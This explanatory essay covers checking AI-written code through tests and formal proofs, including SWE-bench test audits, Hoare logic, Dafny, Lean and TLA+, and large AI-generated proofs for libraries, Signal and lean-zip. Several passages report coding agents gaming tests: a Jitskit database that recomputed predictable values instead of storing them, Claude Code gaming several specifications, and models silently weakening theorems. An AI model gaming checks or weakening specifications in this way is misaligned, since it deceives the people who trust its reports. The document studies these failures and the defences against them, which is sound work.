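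*EvilGenie* (2025) looked more directly for gaming by coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gaming was far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, which fits the idea that agents fall back on the tests when the request doesn't settle what to do. But the study included only 9 ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, gaming became less frequent as the models became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 gamed ambiguous problems at a higher rate. The researchers could not rule out that gaming was moving to harder tasks rather than disappearing.

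### How often do benchmark tests get it wrong?

Companies that advertise a coding agent's benchmark score also rely on tests to recognise correct code. One of the best-known benchmarks, SWE-bench, gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project and runs tests from that project on its fix. People screened the 500 tasks in a subset called SWE-bench Verified for fairness.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) re-examined 877 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests on the Verified tasks. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests. When the researchers ran all of them, 68 fixes (8 percent) turned out to be wrong. They then compared the fixes with the developers' own on newly generated inputs, and 260 behaved differently on at least one. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these fixes by hand. They judged 22 wrong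 and 4 right but could not decide about the other 51, often because they couldn't tell what the program should have done, even with the code, the issue and the developers' fix. More than a third of the fixes they judged wrong contained faulty changes beyond what the developers had altered.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) used an idea from mutation testing to strengthen the Verified tests. Its method creates plausible but wrong fixes that the existing tests accept, then adds tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted fixes, about 20 percent. All of the top 30 submissions changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

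Some of those rejected fixes may have been right. *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own fix, and revised or removed those tests. The two audits cover different sets of fixes, so their results can't simply be averaged, but it seems likely that between a twelfth and a fifth of the fixes that passed were wrong.

Tests can also reject correct code, and audits in 2026 found many that did. For OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, but the faulty tasks found here already make up about 16 percent of it. OpenAI then audited a successor benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding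 evaluations* and estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, this estimate is based on an automated process that flagged 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks and human annotators who flagged 34.1 percent.

Many of these tests require something the agent could not know. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software projects. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file location that the task description didn't mention and an agent could not infer. Parts of a project with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one.

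A test suite can thus accept wrong programs and also reject correct ones, and fixing one fault can worsen the other. For example, adding tests that copy the behaviour of an existing solution will catch more wrong programs, but will also reject correct ones that work differently. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that benchmark publishers should release an audit with every leaderboard, including any hidden requirements in the tests. Few companies have outsiders audit the tests for their own products, and there is no obvious reason to expect those tests to be better than the benchmark tests.

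### The database that stopped storing data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built Jitskit, a system in which several AI agents design, write, test and repeatedly improve a database for a particular use. They worked with key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a name and return it on request. They chose these partly because correctness looked easy to check, since a read must return the last value written under that name.

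In one early run, after about 12 rounds without progress, the database suddenly became about six times faster and still passed its correctness tests. The jump surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found that the program no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one when it was read. All the answers were right, but nobody could have used the database for their own data.

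More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because p for this fault was zero on the benchmark's data, though close to 1 on real data. In the longest run Liu and colleagues report, their tests made up to 1.07 billion checks that a read returned the value the program had last been given, and all of these would pass if the values were predictable. They recommend using values the program can't reconstruct and adding checks that force it to store them, such as restarting the database and reading them back. They also gave Jitskit an auditing agent that periodically checks the code for such shortcuts and writes new tests to catch them.

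Krentsel and colleagues, largely the same team, later used the case to distinguish two problems. One is a requirement gap, since nobody had written down that a store must store the values its users supply. The other is what they call a model gap, a mismatch between test conditions and the real world, which arose here because real values, unlike the test values, aren't predictable. They argue that fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

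The first half of this diagnosis is debatable. An example specification in the Jitskit paper requires a read to return the last value written. If that applies to every possible value, it already rules out the shortcut, because a program can't recalculate arbitrary data it hasn't stored. On this reading, the requirement was good enough, and the tests failed to enforce it because they covered too narrow a range of values.

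Liu and colleagues also ran Claude Code on its own, with the same model (Opus 4.7) and number of rounds as Jitskit but without the auditing agent. They report gaming in at least four of the 18 database specifications. With the auditor, Jitskit produced databases for all 18, and each passed both the original tests and those the auditor had added. Liu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the databases are ready for use, since a program may still break a rule that nobody has written down.

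A second group, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), had trouble even with the auditor. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, they gave Jitskit a $50 budget to build a key-value store for their own hardware. The store was fast, but it could accept a change to a value and then fail to keep it. Their ordinary-language description of how the database should behave when several operations overlap had allowed this.

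In another of their experiments, the code was fast and passed its tests, but it contained a data race, a fault that appears only when operations on the same data overlap in a particular way. The same test may give different results when run twice, and there are far too many possible orderings to try them all. Zheng and colleagues found the race by reading the code. They now propose that agents be required to prove their databases correct for every possible ordering.

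## How does a formal specification make it possible to prove code correct?

A proof works from the text of a program, without running it. Even a short program may accept infinitely many inputs, but it handles them all with the same few lines of code, so an argument about those lines can cover every input. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces this approach to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969.

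### What a proof claims

The usual way to state such a claim comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. In today's notation, a Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

where P is a precondition, C is a piece of code and Q is a postcondition. The triple claims that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. For example, this triple is true for any integer x:

{x < 10} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}

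Hoare's rule for an assignment like this one is to replace x in the postcondition with its new value, x + 1, and check whether the result, x + 1 ≤ 10, follows from the precondition. It does, which proves the assignment correct without running the code.

A triple guarantees Q only if P is true at the start and the code finishes, since code that never finishes produces no result for Q to describe. This guarantee is called partial correctness, and it means that any result the code produces will be right. Total correctness means that the code will also finish.

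Hoare's own example shows why the difference matters. It divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y <= r do
  (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
```

To divide x = 17 by y = 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, which leaves a quotient q of 3 and a remainder r of 2. Hoare proves that when the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The proof assumes only that all the numbers are non-negative integers, so it also covers y = 0, even though the program then subtracts zero forever. The proof is still valid because it only establishes partial correctness, and Hoare notes that the 1969 rules give no basis for proving that a program finishes. A proof of total correctness would need the precondition y > 0.

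### A proof from start to finish

Consider a function that takes an array of integers and a number k, and returns the first position of k, or −1 if k is absent. Positions count from zero, so the first position of 3 in `[7, 3, 5, 3]` is 1. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use the same task, with a sorted array, to illustrate faulty specifications. The version below adapts a search function from the official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

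```
method FindFirst(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == -1 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != k
  ensures r != -1 ==> 0 <= r < a.Length && a[r] == k
  ensures r != -1 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < r ==> a[j] != k
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != k
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    if a[i] == k { return i; }
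    i := i + 1;
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `forall j ::` means "for every j". If the result r is −1, k must be nowhere in the array. Otherwise, r must be a valid position that holds k, and no earlier position may hold k. The guide's version lacks the last `ensures` line, so it would accept any position that holds k. With that line, there is exactly one correct answer for each array and each k. There is no precondition because the function should work for every array.

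The code checks one position at a time, starting from 0. It returns the position if it finds k there and otherwise moves to the next. The loop makes the proof difficult because it may run four times or four million times, depending on the array. The solution is an invariant, a condition that holds when the program reaches the loop and still holds after each pass. The important invariant here is that k occurs nowhere before the current position, i. The other is that i stays between 0 and the length of the array.

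The proof has to show three things.

*The invariant holds at the start.* When i is 0, there are no earlier positions where k could occur.

*Each pass keeps the invariant true.* Assume that k occurs nowhere before i and that the loop runs again, so i is less than the length. If `a[i]` is k, the function returns and the loop ends. Otherwise, k is not at position i, so it occurs nowhere before i + 1. The program then adds 1 to i, and the invariant holds for the new value. Since i was less than the length, the new value is at most the length.

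*The invariant implies the postcondition when the function exits.* The function can finish in two ways. If the loop runs to the end, i is no longer less than the length, and by the invariant it is not greater, so i equals the length. "Nowhere before i" then means nowhere in the array, and −1 is the right answer. If the function returns early, position i holds k and, by the invariant, no earlier position does, so i is the first position that holds k.

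Together, these arguments work like mathematical induction and cover arrays of every length. They also show where a mistake would be. If the programmer had written `while i < a.Length - 1`, a common slip, the invariant would still hold at the start and after each pass, but the loop would stop before checking the last position, so the argument for returning −1 would fail. A test would reveal this fault only if k were in the last position and nowhere else.

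So far, the proof establishes only partial correctness, meaning that the answer is correct if the function finishes. If the programmer had forgotten the line `i := i + 1`, all three arguments would still hold, because a loop that changes nothing can't make its invariant false. But the function would check position 0 forever unless k were there. To rule this out, the `decreases` line names a quantity, here the number of positions left to check, that gets smaller with each pass and can't fall below zero. An array of length n allows at most n passes, so the function always finishes.

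### Leaving the argument to a solver

Programmers rarely write out such proofs by hand. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls designing the rules so that one could easily extract "verification conditions" from a program with enough assertions in it. These are logical formulas that together imply that the program is correct. For `FindFirst`, the condition for one pass through the loop is, with n for the length of the array:

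If 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and a[j] ≠ k for every j with 0 ≤ j < i, and i < n, and a[i] ≠ k,
then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n, and a[j] ≠ k for every j with 0 ≤ j < i + 1.

The resulting condition is a statement about numbers, with no loop or assignment. Dafny generates such conditions automatically and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that would make a condition false. If it can show that there are none, it has proved the condition. Verus, a verifier for Rust code, also uses Z3.

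These tools also check some properties that the specification doesn't mention. Dafny requires a proof that every array access is within bounds, and Verus requires a proof that arithmetic does not overflow. The Verus guide has a function that multiplies a number by 8 using 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Verus rejects it because an input of 100 would exceed that range when the function first doubles it. Verus accepts the function once a precondition limits the input to between −16 and 15. It then rejects a call with 20, because the caller must prove that the precondition holds.

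Verifiers check each function separately, relying on the specifications of the functions it calls and ignoring their code. This keeps the conditions small, but a weak postcondition can prevent the verifier from proving things about code that calls the function. The Dafny guide gives the example of an absolute value function whose postcondition is only that the result is not negative. Dafny can't then prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, since a function that always returned 0 would meet the same postcondition. In a program made of many verified functions, programmers will therefore discover some weak specifications when they aren't enough to prove another function correct. This doesn't help with the outermost functions, whose results go to people and not to other verified code.

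### What a failed proof means

If Dafny accepts `FindFirst`, the code meets its specification, provided that Dafny and Z3 work properly. According to the Dafny guide, a rejection has two main causes, which can be difficult to tell apart: either the code doesn't meet its specification, or it does but Dafny can't prove it.

Deleting the two `invariant` lines from `FindFirst` produces a failure of the second kind. The program does what it did before, but Dafny rejects it. Without an invariant, the only fact Dafny can use after the loop is that i is no longer less than the length, which doesn't establish where k is. Solvers also usually need help with proofs by induction, according to the Verus guide. Better tools will reduce such failures but can't eliminate them, because no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it is provable. Turing and Alonzo Church showed this in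 the 1930s, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts.

If the code and the specification disagree, a failed proof doesn't show which one is wrong. Another example in the Dafny guide is a method that takes two integers x and y and returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`. The postcondition requires `less` to be smaller than x and `more` to be larger than x. Dafny rejects this because y might be zero or negative. The guide adds a precondition that y is positive, and the same code then passes. This is sensible if callers only need positive values of y. If they also need negative ones, the precondition is too strong, and the code should have changed instead. A coding agent told to make the proof succeed could add the precondition or change the code.

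A failed proof costs time, but it doesn't let wrong code through.

### Proofs that a small program can check

With Dafny and Verus, the user has to trust a solver, which is a large and complicated program. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) require less trust because they use an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

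For the loop in `FindFirst`, an explicit proof would take any position j before i + 1 and consider two cases. If j is before i, `a[j]` is not k because of the invariant. If j equals i, `a[j]` is not k because the program has just checked it. The kernel confirms that both conclusions follow and that the two cases cover every such j.

People don't usually write every step of a proof themselves. They write commands called tactics, which tell the assistant, for instance, to split a proof into cases or use induction, and the tactics produce the detailed proof. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated, but according to Lean's reference manual, the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false statement pass. A second kernel, written by other programmers, can check the same proof again. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users have to rely on, points out that this second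 kernel need not share any code with Lean.

Proof assistants have required more labour than SMT solvers, because people have had to supply many steps that a solver finds automatically. The two approaches are now converging. Lean (2026) describes a tactic called `grind`, which uses techniques from SMT solvers but still produces a proof for Lean's kernel to check. Other tools bring ordinary code into Lean. Aeneas, for example, translates Rust programs so that users can verify them there.

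### Checking a design before the code exists

`FindFirst` runs on an array that nothing else is changing. When operations can overlap, faults like the data race in Zheng and colleagues' database become possible. Engineers often look for such faults in the design, before they write any code.

TLA+ is a language for describing designs, created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. As *TLA+ By Example* explains, a TLA+ specification lists the variables that make up the system's state, the possible starting states, the transitions between states, and invariants that must hold in every state the system can reach. A model checker called TLC begins with the starting states and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. If a state violates an invariant, TLC stops and prints the steps that led there.

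Learn TLA+'s *An Example* uses a bank with two customers. Alice and Bob have $10 each, and two transfers from Alice to Bob run at the same time. Each transfer first checks that Alice has enough money and then moves it. The rule to check is that Alice's balance never falls below zero. If both transfers are for $6, the following can happen:

| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| Transfer 1 checks that Alice has at least $6 | 10 | 10 |
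| Transfer 2 checks that Alice has at least $6 | 10 | 10 |
| Transfer 1 moves $6 | 4 | 16 |
| Transfer 2 moves $6 | −2 | 22 |

Such a list of steps is called a counterexample trace. Either transfer would be harmless on its own, and a test that ran one after the other would pass. The two checks and two moves can interleave in six ways, four of which put both checks before either move. TLC tries all six for every pair of amounts from $1 to $20. By default, it searches for a broken invariant by exploring states in order of their distance from the start, so it reports one of the shortest traces. A developer can read this one in a few seconds and see that the fix is to make the check and the move a single step that nothing can interrupt.

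If TLC completes its search without finding a violation, the invariant holds in every reachable state of the model. This result is as certain as a proof, but it applies only to the model. It doesn't cover a third transfer or an amount of $4,997, and TLC can't search an infinite range of amounts. It also doesn't automatically apply to the program. The bank model assumes that money leaves Alice's account and reaches Bob's at the same instant, which would be true if the database guaranteed it. An earlier version in the same tutorial treats these as separate steps, and TLC finds a state in which the money has left one account and not reached the other. If an agent writes code that uses separate steps, the code will have this fault even though the approved design does not.

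### Why nobody has to read the proof

Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it took great ingenuity. A checker rejects a proof if any step is invalid, so nobody needs to read an accepted proof to know that the theorem holds, even if a student, a buggy tactic or a language model wrote it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* is a programmer's account of having Claude write a 7,800-line proof in Rocq about part of a compiler. Claude wrote a piece, ran the checker, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for hours without supervision.

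In `FindFirst`, the `invariant` and `decreases` lines are also part of the proof, so a wrong one can make verification fail but can't make a wrong program pass. To know what the function returns, a reviewer needs to read only the three `ensures` lines and any preconditions. If an agent later rewrites the loop but leaves those lines unchanged, the reviewer has nothing new to read.

The reviewer does have to make sure that they stay the same. According to the account of the Rocq proof, language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. For example, an agent could add the precondition that the array is empty and replace the body of `FindFirst` with `return -1`. Dafny would accept this, since −1 is the right answer for every empty array. Added preconditions are harder to judge because some are legitimate. The binary search in Verus' *Example* requires a sorted array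 because the method doesn't work without one, but it also requires that the array contain the number. A reviewer who wanted −1 for a missing number would have to notice the second requirement.

Lean's *Comparator* guards against altered theorems. The reader writes the statement in one file, and the untrusted author supplies a proof in another. The tool checks that the proof is of the same statement, that it uses only the assumptions the reader has allowed, and that the kernel accepts it. The protection is weaker if the author also supplies definitions that the statement uses. For example, an author who has to settle whether a conjecture is true could define the answer as the conjecture itself and prove that the two are equivalent. According to the tool's documentation, someone or something else must therefore always check such definitions.

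A proof's assumptions need checking because the difficult part may be among them. In Verus, the command `assume` makes the solver accept a statement without proof, and after `assume(false)` it will accept anything, including 2 + 2 = 5. Another marker makes Verus trust a function's specification without checking its code, which is useful for things like printing to the screen but would also hide a bug in that code. Lean's counterpart is `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals it by listing everything a theorem assumes, including any gaps in the other theorems it relies on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but an entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. Lean's manual recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same caution as deliberate attempts to mislead.

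Even a complete proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything assumed without proof, such as the rules of logic, the kernel, the hardware and the specification itself. *Trust* explains that a Lean proof is about the program as its author wrote it, so anyone who runs the compiled version also relies on the compiler. Faults in these parts can undermine a valid proof, but many projects share the same kernels and compilers, so far more people have reason to examine them than would read one company's code.

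The specification is usually new for each program, and no other part of the system can correct errors in it. Hoare wrote in 2009 that verification can't protect against these errors. He had once expected proof to replace much of testing, but he also wrote that treating proof and testing as competing methods had been a mistake.

Understanding even the three lines of `FindFirst` takes some knowledge of Dafny. They describe the array as it is when the function finishes, but they don't require the function to leave it unchanged. Read literally, they would allow a function that overwrites every element with a number other than k and then correctly reports that k is absent. Dafny rejects such a function because a method may change an existing array only if its specification includes a `modifies` line that names the array. A reviewer who doesn't know that rule can't tell from the three lines whether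 such a function is allowed.

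## What have AI-written proofs of real software established?

Until recently, few organisations could afford to prove their software correct. The usual point of comparison is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) of about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof establishes that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025), or about 23 lines of proof per line of C and 435 lines of C per person-year. At the same rate, proving the 110,000-line operating system kernel in SpecBench correct would take about 250 person-years.

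In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would change these economics. Because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a language model makes up, he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". Within a year, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each announced proofs many times longer than seL4's, though the theorems were quite different.

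### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing it (running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes).

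To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a small entry point that passes the generated bytes to it. For an imaginary library that reads image files, the entry point might look like this in C:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    image *img = read_image(data, size);
    if (img != NULL) {
        assert(img->width > 0);
        free_image(img);
    }
    return 0;
}
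```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. Most of these inputs aren't valid images, and nobody has to work out the correct picture for any of them. The test fails if the library crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or reports an image whose width is not positive.

These conditions already form a specification, but a fuzzer checks it only on the inputs it happens to try. Anthropic restated the expected outcomes of existing fuzz tests as properties of the compiled programs, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes. For each of 239 entry points, the theorem has roughly this form:

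When started on the modelled computer with any input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The total length given in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) is 900 times that of the seL4 proof. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Nobody is going to read proofs of either length. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines per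 instruction. The proofs are probably this long partly because machine code has no arrays or named variables, only numbered memory locations and a few registers, so a proof has to track many details that a proof about C could leave out.

A program that crashes on some input can't satisfy the theorem, so trying to prove the theorem can also reveal bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads the text format XML. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of the program. Since people had already been fuzzing these libraries, the bugs are good evidence that attempting a proof finds faults that generated inputs miss. But Claude may have found some of them by reading the code closely, since AI models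 also find many bugs without proving anything.

The 239 entry points are only the successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove, so the number shows how much is now possible but not how often an attempt succeeds. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem is about the fixed program, and anyone still running the old version has the bug.

### What "no crash" leaves out

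The theorem covers every input up to the limit, but it is a very weak description of what a library is for. If `read_image` returned `NULL` for every file, it would pass the imaginary test above, even though nobody could open a picture. The theorem also covers only the code that the entry point runs, and only for the way the entry point uses it. The 123 libraries have 239 entry points, or about two each.

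This weakness made the project possible at such a scale. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash or corrupt its memory, so Anthropic didn't need to ask the users of 123 libraries what the software should do. The libraries' fuzz tests already contained the rest of the specification, including any assertions. A team that wants to prove something specific to its own product has no ready-made specification to start from.

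The model of the computer also covers only a single-threaded program, one that does one thing at a time, running under Linux with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists faults from multiple threads, from libraries loaded while a program runs, and from misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Most laptops and phones use other processors. A compiler produces different instructions for those from the same C code, so the proof doesn't carry over to them, although many bugs in the C code would have shown up on either kind of processor.

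In two smaller results from the same project, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. It also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches the semantics (the rules for what each piece of a program does) of CPython, the standard version of Python.

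The interpreter shows why a proof like this still needs tests. CPython is itself a program, so somebody has to write down its behaviour as logical rules before anyone can prove a theorem about it. The proof can't reveal a mistake in those rules. To look for differences, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and differed for around 850 programs, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET.

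### Why prove the compiled program?

A proof about source code relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly. Writing the proof about the compiled program, or binary, instead removes the need to trust the compiler, and it doesn't matter which language or compiler produced the binary.

The security company Zellic makes this argument for its own project with V12. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published machine-checked proof of how an entire Linux program of this kind behaves on an x86 processor, from start to finish. The proof covers code from glibc, the standard C library that most Linux programs use. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe formally than RISC-V, but many more computers use it. Human experts guided the AI models used in the project.

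Proofs about binaries still require a model, but it describes the processor, and usually the operating system, instead of relying on assumptions about a programming language and its compiler. This seems worthwhile because many projects can share one description of a processor, and engineers can test it against real chips.

### Who decided what to prove about Signal?

A crash is a bug in almost any program, but proving that a messaging app is secure requires a definition of security. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal down to the machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the theorems.

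Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages first need to agree on a secret key over a network that others may be watching. Signal's procedure for this, the PQXDH handshake, is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. A second procedure, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The proofs establish four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy:* an outsider can't learn the key on which the two people agree.
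- *Authentication:* a message that appears to come from someone really does.
- *Forward secrecy:* an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security:* after a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secure again once the two devices have exchanged fresh ones.

Each line leaves out decisions that a formal specification has to include. For forward secrecy, the specification must define which keys the attacker can steal and when. If it let the attacker steal only one key when a real attacker would get three, the definition would be too weak, even though the proof would still be valid.

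AlphaProof Code prevents the agents that write proofs from making these decisions. In the German news report *AlphaProof Code*, Schock (2026) explains that human experts decide what the system should prove. An agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification. An agent that found the theorem too hard therefore couldn't weaken it, for instance by assuming that nobody is watching the network.

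The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of AArch64, the instruction set of most modern phones. Schock reports that people had to review only about 1 percent of the code base.

This ratio is the best evidence so far that reviewing a specification can save a great deal of reading. But 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and cryptographic definitions in Lean are hard to read. DeepMind had experts to read them, and Signal's staff commented on the method. Other projects could also reuse the description of the processor, which would leave them less to review.

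The researchers also tested whether their specification could be used to detect insecure code. They put two old bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into separate copies of the program. For each copy, the system produced a machine-checked proof of insecurity. This is mutation testing applied to a specification instead of a set of tests. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents had not searched hard enough. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both beforehand.

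The theorems are about a small test program built around the unmodified code of libsignal, Signal's own library. The program covers sessions and messages between two people, which is only part of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It doesn't cover group chats or the app itself, so all four properties would still hold if the app displayed a private message on a locked screen.

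Proofs about cryptography also make assumptions about the attacker. The paper contains both of the usual kinds of proof, symbolic and computational. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and examine whether an attacker could get around the encryption by intercepting, replaying or recombining messages. Computational proofs let the attacker try to break the encryption itself, but assume that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. If someone found a fast way to solve one of those problems, a proof that relied on it would still be valid but would no longer show that the encryption is secure.

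### Fuzzing a program that has a proof

One way to find out what a proof is worth is to attack the program. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, did this in 2026 with lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is the round-trip rule for compression. For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1 GB, and every compression level l,

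decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

The round-trip theorem would still hold for a `compress` function that returned its input unchanged, and the property-based test of the same rule would still pass. Other lean-zip proofs cover the parts of the actual compression method. The round-trip theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip's own compressor did not produce, such as one from an attacker.

kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code had a proof, and asked a Claude agent to break it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. Altogether, the program ran more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

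The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file states how large its compressed contents are, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. Given a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), it tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` tool first compares the stated size with the real size of the file. The agents that built lean-zip had not proved any theorem about this part of the program, so the crash didn't contradict any proof.

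The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for its own bookkeeping. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2^64 − 1, like a car's mileage counter. If a file claims the largest possible size, the sum is

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23

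The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then reads as much data into them as the file supplies. This buffer overflow affected every version of Lean up to that time. Verus would have required a proof that the addition can't overflow, but the runtime is written in C++ and is part of the trusted base.

The same unchecked number caused both faults. Specifying and proving that the archive reader never requests more data than the file contains would have prevented the crash. It would also have stopped ZIP files from triggering the fault in the runtime, though other Lean programs could still have triggered that fault.

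The clean result for the verified code is partly due to the language. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in programs with no proofs, and the Claude agent credited Lean's type system in its assessment. Fuzzing can also miss rare faults. If 105 million inputs were chosen at random, there would be about a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a billion. Fuzzers choose inputs better than that, but the claim that every file under 1 GB can be recovered intact after compression rests on the theorem rather than the fuzzing.

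CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program, is an older case where the bugs found were also outside the verified code. kirancodes recounts that researchers who fuzzed it for a paper published in 2011 found no bugs in the verified stages that optimise code, but found some in an unverified stage that first reads the program.

### What a proof takes for granted

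The fault in Lean's runtime shows that an assumption can fail even if thousands of programs rely on it, so it helps if a project lists its assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation, which is funding work to verify software for the Ethereum blockchain, has published such a list for SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. A reader has to trust the statements of the theorems, any axioms they use, the official description of the RISC-V processor, and the tools that translate this description and parts of SP1's Rust code into Lean. Anyone who runs the resulting Lean program also has to trust Lean's runtime. Proof checkers can contain faults too, and Lean's developers note that comparing independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

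Keles complains that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified, and takes little comfort from the label alone. Its meaning differs across the three projects. For the 123 libraries, it means that certain test programs don't crash. For Signal, it means that an attacker with specified powers can't defeat four specified protections. For lean-zip, it means that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Readers need to know which theorem was proved to tell which faults it rules out.

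### Proofs about a model of the code

AI can also read a program's source code and write a model of it in Lean or TLA+, which is much easier than working with machine instructions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, describe an example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a set of tools for building agents, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions.

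Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs were real, but they don't think such a run can show that the code is correct. A developer can check whether a bug in a model of the program is also in the program itself, but has nothing comparable to check if the model has no bugs. The AI may have left an error out of the model or assumed that two operations never overlap, and a proof about the model would still succeed.

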